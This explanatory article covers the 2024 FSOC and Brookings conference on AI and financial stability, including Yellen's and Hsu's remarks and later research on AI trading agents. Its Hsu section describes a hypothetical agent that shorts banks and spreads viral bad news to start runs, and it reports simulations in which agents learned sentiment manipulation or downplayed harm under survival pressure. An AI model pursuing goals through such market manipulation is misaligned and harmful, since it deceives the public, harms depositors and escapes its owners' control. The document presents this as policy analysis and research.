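# The June 2024 FSOC and Brookings Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability

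## What was the conference, and who took part?

The Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability took place in Washington, D.C., on 6 and 7 June 2024. Its hosts were the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of US regulators that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, and the Brookings Institution, a research institute. Regulators, bankers, technologists, academics and consumer advocates discussed whether the spread of AI through banks, insurers and markets could make the financial system less able to withstand shocks, and how supervisors should respond.

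### The Council and its powers

Congress created FSOC in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The United States divides financial regulation among many agencies, and some observers, including regulators, thought gaps between those agencies had hampered the response to problems building before the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, people saw FSOC as a way to make regulators work together and look beyond their narrow remits to systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one place spreads until it impairs the whole financial system.

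The Council has fifteen members, ten of whom vote. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other voting members are an independent insurance expert, whom the President appoints, and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration. Two federal office directors and three state regulators advise without a vote.

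FSOC cannot impose requirements on a firm, market or product, so it cannot tell a bank how to test an AI model. If it finds a threat, it can recommend action to the agency with authority over the matter, or to Congress if no agency has authority. The Congressional Research Service found that FSOC had used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency only once in fifteen years, for money market funds in 2012, and that Congress had not acted on the recommendations it received. FSOC's strongest power is to designate, by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, a nonbank financial firm for Federal Reserve supervision or a payment or clearing system for stricter standards. It designated four firms for Federal Reserve supervision, and all four designations had ended by 2018.

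The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a similar account in *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. It says the Council makes nonbinding recommendations in its annual reports and has not recently used its other powers. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Council had the equivalent of 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million. In practice, the chair sets the agenda, and the Council's priorities change with the Treasury Secretary. Bringing people together and publishing warnings are therefore a large part of what the Council can do.

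### Why AI was on the agenda

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) distinguishes between a shock and a vulnerability. A shock is an adverse event from inside or outside the financial system. A vulnerability is a weakness that could turn a shock into wider damage, whether or not any damage is under way. The bank failures of March 2023, which FSOC reviewed in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), illustrate the difference. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank withdrew more than a fifth of the banks' deposits in one day. The banks were already vulnerable because they managed risk poorly and relied heavily on uninsured deposits, and digital banking and social media sped up the run.

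The Financial Stability Oversight Council had set out its general approach a few weeks before that report, in its *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023). Members adopted the framework on 3 November 2023, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FSOC Approves Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risks* reports that the vote was unanimous. The framework defines financial stability as the financial system's capacity to withstand events that might weaken its ability to serve the economy, for instance by handling payments and managing risks. It defines a threat as anything that could "substantially impair" that ability. The Council added this second definition after some commenters complained that the draft, read alone, might cover even trivial problems.

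The framework lists eight vulnerabilities: leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (funding long-term assets with short-term debt), interconnections, operational risks, complexity or opacity, inadequate risk management, concentration, and destabilising activities. It also describes four ways damage can spread. Firms may lose money on their exposures to a failing party, rapid sales may drive down asset prices, a service with no ready substitute may stop, or fear may spread to other firms merely because they look similar. The framework is not binding, and the Council refused to set numerical thresholds, reasoning that a threshold useful in one sector may be irrelevant in another.

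Some of these categories fit AI easily. Concentration covers important services that a few firms supply and that customers could not quickly replace at a similar price, and dependence on a handful of cloud or model suppliers fits that description well. Opacity fits less well. The Council applies it to markets, activities and firms whose structure outsiders cannot readily determine, and its sample measures include how many affiliates a company has and how many jurisdictions it operates in. Neither number would help a supervisor dealing with a credit model whose output the bank cannot explain.

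In the annual report its voting members approved on 14 December 2023, the Financial Stability Oversight Council identified the use of AI in financial services as an emerging vulnerability for the first time. It was one of 14 vulnerabilities in the report, along with commercial property, short-term funding markets and cybersecurity. Financial institutions already used AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on retail credit. The Council thought generative AI, which produces text, code or images, might speed up adoption.

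Its first concern was explainability. Many AI systems are black boxes, so a bank may struggle to judge whether a model is sound or whether it masks biased results in lending. AI also depends more on data than older methods did, in which a person usually chose the variables before the analysis. An AI model can fit its training data too closely and then fail in new conditions. Generative systems can also produce convincing falsehoods, answer the same question differently at different times, and draw on sources that the user cannot identify. Reliance on large datasets and outside vendors also creates privacy and cybersecurity risks.

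Nearly all of this concerns what may go wrong inside a single institution. The Council's pages on AI said little about how a bad model at one bank would harm the whole financial system. At the meeting that approved the report, Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, said the challenges it detailed were at the "micro level". He worried more about herding, in which many market participants make the same trades at once and enlarge price swings. National Mortgage News' *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* quoted his remark that AI could "heighten financial fragility" if many firms took the same signal from one underlying model or data supplier, perhaps without knowing it. That argument explains better than the report's list why a council concerned with systemic risk would take up AI.

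The Council made modest recommendations, including that regulators keep up with developments in AI, and noted that existing rules on risk management and fair lending might apply. It also asked financial institutions, market participants and regulators to "further build expertise and capacity to monitor AI innovation and usage". Condon (2023) reported in *Janet Yellen is worried about AI's potential threat to U.S. financial stability* that Yellen, as Treasury Secretary and FSOC chair, had signalled that AI would be a top priority for 2024. But Condon found few specific regulatory proposals in the report.

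The conference grew out of that request for expertise. In a preview, the Brookings Institution's *Strengthening our understanding of AI’s potential risks and rewards* (2024), the hosts described the event as one way FSOC was fulfilling the recommendation. The claim is fair but easy to satisfy, since the recommendation set no deadline or measure of success, and almost any serious meeting on the subject would have counted towards it.

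### Format and programme

The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the conference on 11 March 2024 in *FSOC and the Brookings Institution to host Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The conference's stated purposes were to discuss the potential systemic risks of AI in financial services, explore the balance between innovation and caution, and share insights on effective oversight. The Treasury did not promise a rule, a vote or a joint statement in the announcement.

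According to the Benton Institute's copy of the event notice, *2024 Conference on Artificial Intelligence & Financial Stability* (2024), the first day ran from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. at the Treasury, and the second from 9.30 a.m. to 3 p.m. at Brookings. Attendance was by invitation only, but the event was streamed, on the record and open to the media.

In *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Sandra Lee told the audience on the first afternoon that it was "the first time in almost a decade" that FSOC had hosted a conference of this sort. Her wording implies that the Council had held at least one before.

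Yellen and Michael Hsu gave the two keynotes that afternoon. As Acting Comptroller of the Currency, Hsu headed the OCC, which regulates national banks, and was a voting member of FSOC. The rest of the first day's four-hour programme consisted of three panels, each lasting about an hour at most. One covered the risks that AI might pose to financial stability, another covered ways to promote its safe adoption in the public and private sectors, and the last covered the views of regulators, represented by staff from three FSOC member agencies.

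Lee said the second day would include sessions on the quality of the data behind AI models and on the intersection of the technology sector and finance. The conference ended with breakout sessions, where participants talked more freely about AI and markets, AI regulation, and the "human in the loop", a person who stays involved in decisions that an AI system helps make.

### The speakers

The table lists the eighteen known speakers and moderators with their posts at the time. Almost all the names come from *AI and financial stability* (2024), a summary that the Brookings Institution, one of the hosts, published afterwards.

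| Group | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Officials | Janet Yellen, Treasury Secretary and FSOC chair; Michael Hsu, Acting Comptroller of the Currency; Sandra Lee, Treasury Deputy Assistant Secretary for FSOC; Todd Conklin, Chief AI Officer at the Treasury and its deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity and infrastructure; Erie Meyer, Chief Technologist, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Scott White, Virginia Commissioner of Insurance; Fabio Natalucci, Deputy Director, Monetary and Capital Markets Department, International Monetary Fund |
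| Finance and its advisers | Terah Lyons, Global Head of AI Policy, JPMorgan Chase; Samara Cohen, Chief Investment Officer of ETF and Index Investments, BlackRock; Keith Toney, Executive Vice President, Discover; Anuj Mallick, Partner, EY |
| Technology | Dominic Delmolino, Vice President of Worldwide Public Sector Technology & Innovation, Amazon Web Services |
| Academics and research institutes | Hilary Allen, Professor of Law, American University; Nicol Turner Lee, Senior Fellow, Brookings; Aaron Klein, Senior Fellow, Brookings |
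| Civil society | Lisa Rice, CEO, National Fair Housing Alliance; Jo Ann Barefoot, CEO and co-founder, Alliance for Innovative Regulation |
| Press | Jon Fortt, CNBC (moderator) |

Few of these people can be placed in the programme with certainty. Yellen, Hsu and Sandra Lee spoke on 6 June. A trade news article, Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Disagree on Financial AI Use* (2024), places Allen and Cohen at the Treasury session but does not specify their panel. They may have sat on the panel on stability risks, which would suit their subjects, herding and the use of machine learning in trading. Barefoot's organisation, AIR, announced her as a featured speaker in *2024 Conference on Artificial Intelligence & Financial Stability* (2024), but gave no day or session. The three agencies on the regulators' panel have not been identified. Meyer may have sat on that panel, since her agency belongs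 to FSOC, but no published account places her there.

The list is incomplete, but its absences are still informative. Only two of FSOC's ten voting members, Yellen and Hsu, appear on it. Gensler, who had made the case about herding six months earlier, is missing, as is anyone from the Federal Reserve. The only technology company is a cloud supplier, with nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models many financial firms were then trying out. Hedge funds, exchanges and small banks also have no known speaker. Brookings Institution staff wrote that trade associations attended, but didn't name any. Some of these gaps may reflect whom the staff chose to quote.

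### The state of the record

Prepared speeches, official press releases, a little trade reporting and the Brookings summary record what people said at the conference. The summary also links to videos of the full event, which are the fullest record of the panels. The summary is organized by theme rather than by session, and the copied event notice has only the word "Forthcoming" under its agenda, so neither shows who was on each panel.

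The texts differ in how closely they record the event. The U.S. Department of the Treasury published the speeches of Yellen and Sandra Lee "as prepared for delivery", so what they said on the day may have differed. *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Treasury release from the first evening, summarises both keynotes but covers the panels in a single sentence.

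The OCC (2024) announced that Hsu had spoken at the conference "via livestream" and had separately issued written remarks to expand on the subject. Those remarks, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024), carry the heading "Remarks in Support of" the conference. They are an essay to accompany the talk, not a transcript of it. Several passages that the Brookings summary presents as part of his keynote match the essay almost word for word, so either Hsu read much of it aloud or the summary's wording came from the essay.

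The summary is often the only written source for what the panellists said. It is selective, it comes from one of the hosts, and its editors altered quotations "for clarity". It gives most speakers one or two sentences, without replies from anyone who disagreed. Broadband Breakfast's article helps a little because it reports Allen and Cohen at greater length and contrasts their views.

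## What did Janet Yellen say about AI's benefits and risks?

Yellen (2024), in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, discussed AI's benefits, then its risks, and spent most of the prepared text on what the Treasury and FSOC were doing about both. She named five sources of risk in three sentences and said little about how any of them would spread from one firm to the financial system.

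### The benefits

Yellen said that financial firms had been using AI, broadly defined, for many years in forecasting and portfolio management. She said its ability to detect anomalies had helped fight fraud and illicit finance, and that firms had automated many customer support services. In her view, AI "when used appropriately" had improved efficiency, accuracy and access to financial products.

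Most of this describes older AI, such as fraud detectors that learn what ordinary payments look like and flag unusual ones, and forecasting models that make predictions from past figures. Yellen presented generative AI as a source of future benefits, saying that it and advances in language processing and image recognition had created "new opportunities" to make financial services cheaper and easier to access. She gave no figures for the existing or future benefits.

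The good record of older AI systems is weak evidence that newer ones are reliable. Hariom Tatsat, a director in Barclays' risk AI division, explained why in a May 2026 panel discussion recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Banks came to trust predictive models partly because repeating an experiment gave the same result and because staff could explain the output to some extent, for instance to a customer who had been refused a loan. Generative models are harder to explain and can produce made-up figures.

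### The risks, and how each could spread

Yellen put the complexity and opacity of AI models first among the risks, as FSOC's annual report had. The danger to the financial system begins when a bank loses money because of a model it could not properly check. If a lender fails because of a faulty model and outsiders cannot inspect other lenders' models, investors and depositors cannot tell which lenders have the same fault. They may withdraw money from every lender, including sound ones.

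Yellen next listed "inadequate risk management frameworks to account for AI risks". She named both this risk and opacity without explaining them. A bank that tests a credit model only on data from calm years may take heavy losses in a recession, which hurts its owners. But if most banks run the same kind of test, they will approve models that break down in the same conditions and take losses at the same time, when few healthy banks are left to buy assets or take over the lending.

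Yellen said that concentration among the vendors that develop models and provide data and cloud services could "amplify existing third-party service provider risks". Banks already depend on outside companies for much of their computing, and AI adds to that dependence. A bank that buys models from two vendors as a precaution might find that both run on the same cloud. An outage there could stop fraud checks or payments at many banks on the same day, and none could switch quickly to a substitute.

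Yellen's last warning was that faulty data could perpetuate biases in financial decisions or introduce new ones. She did not connect this with financial stability. The direct harm is to people, such as a borrower whom a lender wrongly refuses. But if many lenders buy the same flawed data, the effects could be wider. They might all cut credit to one region at once, which would lower property prices there and weaken the collateral behind their existing loans. They might also all underestimate the same risk and lend too much.

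The remaining risk was the "interconnections that emerge as many market participants rely on the same data and models". This describes herding, though Yellen's prepared text never used the word. Gensler had made the argument explicitly six months earlier, and at the conference itself the law professor Hilary Allen warned of lockstep trading.

### Why a shared model matters

Suppose, for example, that 100 firms each use a model to decide how much of an asset to sell, and that each firm typically misjudges the amount by $10 million, sometimes selling too much and sometimes too little. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the typical total error is $100 million. If all 100 firms use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each of them, the errors add up to $1 billion, even though no single firm has become less accurate.

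Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let n be the number of firms, σ the typical error of each firm (its standard deviation), and ρ the correlation between any two firms' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical total error is then

σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the result is about $711 million. The first n under the root represents the firms' own errors, and n(n−1) counts each pair of firms twice. The 100 firms form 4,950 pairs, so even a slight correlation matters. At ρ = 0.01, the total is already $141 million.

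In every version of the example, a supervisor who examined the 100 firms one at a time would find the same $10 million error at each. The versions differ in ρ, which nobody can observe at a single firm.

The example leaves out the effect of sales on prices. An extra $1 billion of sales may barely move prices in a large market if investors using other methods are ready to buy. It could move prices much more in a small market, particularly if the drop led the same models to sell again.

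### Later evidence on herding

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), have since run a laboratory experiment in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* defines herding narrowly, as a trader disregarding its own private information to follow the market. It sets aside "model monoculture", where many firms use the same or similar models. The experiment therefore tests whether AI traders copy one another, while Yellen's remark concerned firms that might move together without copying.

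Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used AI agents instead of the professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and is actually worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see the earlier trades and receives a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing its signal, the trader states what it would do if the signal were good and if it were bad. A trader is herding if it would make the same trade in both cases and that trade is in the direction most others have gone.

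The experiment has two main versions. In one, everyone knows that there is news about the asset, so the price fully reflects each trade and following one's own signal always pays. In the other, the market maker who sets the price thinks news is unlikely and adjusts the price too little after each trade, so copying earlier traders can be profitable. The table shows the results of the second version, which Hansen and Lee (2026) reported in a revised draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

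| Share of decisions (Hansen and Lee) | Finance professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader followed its own signal, good or bad | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Trader herded | about 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Herding would have paid | 40% | 37% | 82% |

In the first version, the AI agents followed their signals in 61% of decisions, and the professionals followed theirs in 46%. The AI figure is an average across four models that Hansen and Lee tested separately: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

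The drop in herding is smaller than the contrast between 97% and 51% suggests, because the professionals seldom herded either. Hansen and Lee estimated the 6% figure by simulation. When the professionals departed from their signals in other ways, they mostly declined to trade.

The AI agents also avoided herding for a poor reason. They largely ignored the earlier trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, with the price at 62, Claude 3.7 used the signal alone to value the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have sold on a bad signal. A trader who took the earlier purchases into account would have valued the asset at 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, and would have bought either way.

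This matters because firms will try to correct such mistakes. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was profitable, average earnings in the second version rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, and herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. In simulated markets of such agents, prices usually reached the asset's true value faster, but in a few runs the first traders had wrong signals and herding pushed the price far from it. The 47% isn't a forecast for real markets, where nobody could tell an agent with certainty when herding would be profitable.

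One of Hansen and Lee's side experiments comes closer to Yellen's concern. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade in every decision, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Hansen and Lee treated this as a sign of human bias in the models, but it also shows how firms using the same model could all make the same mistake at once without copying one another.

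The experiment gave its agents private signals, but Liu pointed out in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, comments delivered at a Dallas Fed conference, that almost all the information available to AI is public. It is then unclear what would count as private information, or as ignoring it. This makes the 97% less reassuring, because agents that faithfully follow their own signals will still trade together if they all read the same news. Hansen and Lee conceded that firms' signals may become more alike if they use AI to decide whether news is good or bad. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009, and asked whether the models had simply learned from finance professionals not to herd.

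Other experiments suggest that results depend heavily on the type of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. *Machine Spirits* (2026) also reports wide differences between language models, in simulated markets with six agents and fifty trading periods. It says earlier, more reassuring results may have come from testing too few kinds of model. Hansen and Lee's averages hide such differences too. In the first version of their experiment, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%.

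Using a variety of models should lower the correlation in the formula above. At the Atlanta Fed session, Tatsat recommended that firms use several vendors, because firms that buy from the same vendor may share its errors. The finance professor Thierry Foucault thought that variety in data might help too, though he said he had not researched the question. One online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, and two funds with the same algorithm may reach different conclusions if they feed it different data.

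Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT research fellow, was more worried on the same panel. In his team's simulation, AI traders that could watch the whole market and adapt to it began to move in step once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, and a series of crises followed. Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental" and gave few details of the design, so the 6% figure is one model's result, not a threshold a regulator could use. It does point to a weakness in the case for variety, since traders with different models may still converge if they all react to each other's trades. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument formally and concludes that variety among the underlying models does not rule this out. However, one of its theorems assumes that a key parameter rises when markets are under stress, which no experiment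 has tested.

Regulators have since used the word "herding", which Yellen avoided. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). He returned to the subject on 16 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), which he noted was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he argued that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets. His argument explains how the shared data and models Yellen mentioned could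 cause harm. Barr also said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, so the experiments concern a kind of trading that is not yet common.

Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters lists three worries from the survey: cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow. Herding is not among them, so the 87% figure is not evidence of it.

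### Existing rules and scenario analysis

Yellen named two existing tools and did not ask for new rules. She said regulators were "not starting from scratch or seeking to reinvent the wheel". Model risk management guidance sets out the testing, documentation and oversight that bank regulators expect for the models a bank relies on. Third-party risk management covers a firm's checks on its outside suppliers. She acknowledged that there were "also new issues to confront", but did not say which of them the existing tools would not cover.

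Existing checks on models work best for risks inside a firm. A bank that already has to test a credit model and document its limits can do the same for an AI model, though opacity makes the work harder. These checks are much less useful for the risks of shared models, because a bank may test its model thoroughly and still not know how many competitors use the same one. Similarly, each bank can review its own contract with a cloud company without learning how much of the banking system depends on that company. Someone has to combine this information across firms, and FSOC is a natural body to do it.

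Scenario analysis, in which firms and regulators work through imagined but plausible futures, was the only one of Yellen's suggestions that could meet this need. She thought it suited a fast-changing technology because it might reveal vulnerabilities before they mattered. Regulators have little history for estimating how often a widely used model will fail, but they can ask what would happen if it did. For example, a scenario might have a popular trading model misread a central bank announcement. Each firm would report what it would sell, and the regulators would total the sales and ask who would buy.

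Yellen said only that the method "could also be beneficial". She did not propose such a scenario, give a date or assign the work to any agency. Her firmer announcements were a request for public comment and a roundtable on AI in insurance.

The Bank of England has since taken up a similar idea. In a June 2026 speech, the Bank's Sarah Breeden described earlier stress simulations that ran over several rounds so that participants could react to what others had done. She said AI made such work more important. The Bank was experimenting with partners on simulations to find out which features of an AI agent's design could drive herding. Repeated rounds matter because a single round would miss the reactions to other firms' trades that worry Kedrosky.

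### How the press reported the speech

Several news organisations wrote their stories before Yellen spoke, from excerpts released in advance. Reuters' *Yellen to warn of 'significant risks' from use of AI in finance* and Egan's *Janet Yellen warns AI in finance poses ‘significant risks’*, written for CNN, put the risks in their headlines. Fox Business' *Yellen to warn of 'significant risks' of AI in finance* also led with the risks, though its full headline included the "tremendous opportunities". Yellen used both phrases in one sentence near the end of the speech, where she explained why AI had moved towards the top of the regulators' agendas. The headlines quoted her accurately but made a balanced speech sound more alarming.

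Writing for CNN, Egan explained the risks of herding and concentration more clearly than Yellen had at the Treasury. If many investors rely on tools that give the same answer, Egan pointed out, they may crowd into the same positions and exaggerate market moves in both directions. If one of the few AI suppliers goes down, many Wall Street firms could suffer.

Egan also noticed that the excerpts did not mention hallucinations, the convincing falsehoods that FSOC had described in its annual report six months earlier. The full text does not mention them either, which is a gap.

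Yellen attributed bias to insufficient or faulty data and treated reliance on a few suppliers as a separate problem. Fox Business combined the two risks, reporting that reliance on the same models, data and cloud providers could reinforce biases.

In her prepared text, Yellen named opacity, weak risk management, shared models and concentrated suppliers as risks of AI, but she did not explain how they could harm the financial system. The technology news site MeriTalk wrote incorrectly that she "did not specify AI's potential risks" apart from biased decisions, even though the same article had already quoted her on the other four.

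## What did Michael Hsu and the panellists argue?

Hsu went further than Yellen by describing one way an AI system might set off bank runs and proposing two remedies: checkpoints that a bank must pass before it gives AI a larger role, and a division of responsibility between AI suppliers and their customers. His written remarks, which the OCC released separately, expand on the talk he gave by livestream. The panellists disagreed about AI's effect on markets and about how strictly regulators should treat it.

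### AI as a tool and as a weapon

Hsu divided the risks of AI according to who uses it and why. Banks and other firms use it as a tool to work faster or better. He warned that competition could push them to adopt it before they have built the controls, with a "we'll deal with it later" attitude, and that problems could then grow unnoticed until there is a reckoning.

Hsu's precedents were derivatives before 2008 and crypto before its collapse in 2022. Between 2002 and 2005, trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, outgrew large dealers' capacity to process it. Dealers confirmed trades by hand and fell behind, which made errors more likely to go undetected. They did not fix this partly because slower trading might have cost them business. The example supports his point about competition, but it is less alarming than he suggested. The Government Accountability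 Office report he cited dates from June 2007, and according to its title, joint action by regulators had already dealt with the backlogs successfully.

Hsu listed fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation as ways criminals and hostile states can use AI as a weapon. Cheap voice cloning can fool people's relatives and banks' voice checks. In one deepfake video call, fraudsters imitated a chief financial officer and persuaded an employee to pay out $25 million. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online, and share prices dipped briefly.

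Hsu conceded that the financial impact of such incidents had generally been manageable. He thought the larger danger was that more fraud would make people distrust payments and banking as a whole. His evidence was a survey in which many consumers welcomed extra steps to protect their identity, which shows caution but not a loss of trust.

### Three phases and the gates between them

Hsu based his model of AI adoption on electronic trading. At first, computers gave human traders information and forecasts (inputs). Later they helped traders carry out more complex strategies faster (co-pilots), and eventually they traded by themselves on programmers' instructions (agents). Each phase needed different controls. A trader can ignore a wrong number on a screen, but once algorithms trade on their own, a firm has to guard against flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes.

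He expected AI to develop in the same way and wanted gates between the phases. Before moving to the next phase, a bank would put proper controls in place and establish who was accountable. For example, it might first let a model summarise loan applications, then recommend decisions, and only later approve loans itself.

Hsu argued for gates mainly because he thought firms caught up in a race cannot tell when growth has become dangerous, and so should choose their stopping points in advance. But he left banks to operate the gates themselves, and a bank that fears falling behind has a reason to open them early. He set no test for passing a gate and gave outside examiners no new role beyond the OCC's existing expectation that a bank's controls match its risks. He acknowledged that the phases were conceptual and that other factors might matter, such as whether a product deals directly with customers.

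*Treasury and FSOC Sharpen Focus on Risks of AI*, a law firm's analysis by Hashmall, Sewell and colleagues, likened the gates to putting a human in the loop. The comparison is loose, because managers at a gate decide once whether to enlarge a system's role, while a human in the loop stays involved afterwards. The difference matters more as agents spread. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said having a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". If she is right, a bank that opens the last gate will depend heavily on the controls it built beforehand.

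### The bank-run scenario

Hsu called his scenario the "nightmare paperclip/Skynet scenario" for financial stability. The paperclips come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because making paperclips is its only goal. Skynet is the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Hsu found the financial version "uncomfortably plausible". It runs as follows:

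1. Someone programs an AI agent to maximise stock returns.
2. The agent studies the history of the stock market and finds that bank runs accompany the worst crashes.
3. It finds that high-profile bad news about a bank accompanies runs, and that viral posts can easily spread such news.
4. It takes short positions in a set of banks: it borrows their shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.
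5. It spreads information to start runs on those banks.

Hsu put this scenario in the part of his speech about weapons, although nobody in it wants a bank to fail. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) list malicious use of AI and misalignment, in which a system pursues its goal in ways its owner did not intend, as separate threats to financial stability. Hsu's scenario is a case of misalignment. The distinction matters because defences against criminals would not stop a legitimate firm's own agent, though one of Hsu's gates might. However, the OCC supervises banks, and a hedge fund could build such an agent without passing any of the gates.

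The scenario requires several conditions to hold at once. The agent needs an account that allows short selling and a way to post to many people online. Its goal must be profit, with no effective rule against manipulation. Its developer's safeguards, its owner and its broker must all fail to stop it. Depositors must then believe the posts and withdraw their money, which is more likely if the bank is already weak, as Silicon Valley Bank was.

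Access is the easiest of these conditions to meet. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) records the behaviour of 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents traded only 12 speculative crypto tokens, though, and autonomous trading by generative AI is not yet common, as Barr noted. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because agents might go rogue.

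The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) came closest to testing this. Byrd built a simulated market from five days of real Nasdaq orders and put two agents in it. One learned by trial and error to maximise its returns. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to sound about the stock, and a small language model wrote a social media post in that tone. The other agent traded on the sentiment of the posts.

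Across eight stocks and one fund, the first agent made an average of about $533 a day when it could not post and $803 when it could. The second agent's losses were 14% larger when the first could post. Byrd had instructed the first agent only to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what its actions meant. The result supports Hsu's view that a bare instruction to make money can lead to manipulation. It is weaker support for the rest of his scenario, because Byrd supplied the means of posting, the second agent could not learn to distrust the posts, results varied widely between runs, and the simulation had no depositors.

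Safeguards that rely on a model's own judgement may also fail. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models that judged 92 memes in isolation called 81 of them harmful. When the models acted as agents under pressure to survive in a simulated market, they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes. Choosing harmful content also lost the agents points, so it didn't serve their goal.

A lone agent might still struggle to move a large market. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which agents traded and talked to one another, and made some of them deliberately manipulative. About five manipulators were enough to give a market of 100 agents an even chance of collapse, and about 44 were needed in a market of 2,000. A fixed number of manipulators did less damage as the market grew, but more when their messages could reach more agents.

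A bank run may not need a manipulator. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster told bank regulators that they were not prepared for an "agentic AI bank run". He explained to Banking Dive that depositors might give their personal AI agents standing orders to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. Every agent would then be doing what its owner had asked. Foster's scenario requires fewer failures than Hsu's and seems likelier, though it too depends on many people giving agents control of their accounts.

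### The Air Canada case and shared responsibility

Hsu said that AI makes it easier to disclaim responsibility for bad outcomes than any other technology in recent memory. His main example was a case against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

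Hsu was most interested in Air Canada's defence that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. He took this to mean that the airline believed the chatbot was more like a "separate legal entity" than a web page or an employee. The tribunal used that phrase to describe what the defence implied, and the airline never explained its reasoning.

He then argued that the company running the underlying language model could fix the chatbot far more easily than Air Canada could, yet Air Canada alone had to pay. The facts of the case do not support his argument. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said the airline's chatbot predated generative AI. The tribunal received no evidence about how it worked. In February 2023, an airline representative told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which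 suggests Air Canada could correct the mistake itself.

The argument is stronger for a bank that builds on another company's model. Hsu recounted a conversation with a bank's chief executive, whose staff had found that an AI algorithm could safely offer credit to many applicants the bank had refused. But they also found that nobody could easily explain its decisions. If such an algorithm came from a supplier, the bank would have to answer for decisions it could neither explain nor easily correct.

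Hsu proposed giving responsibility to those most able to affect the outcome. In cloud computing, a shared responsibility model divides operating, maintenance and security duties between the supplier and the customer, depending on the service. He suggested a similar division for AI across the computing infrastructure, the model and the application. A developer might then have to correct a flaw in its model, while the bank was responsible for how it used the model. He thought the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within a federal standards agency, could work out the details with its consortium of more than 280 organisations.

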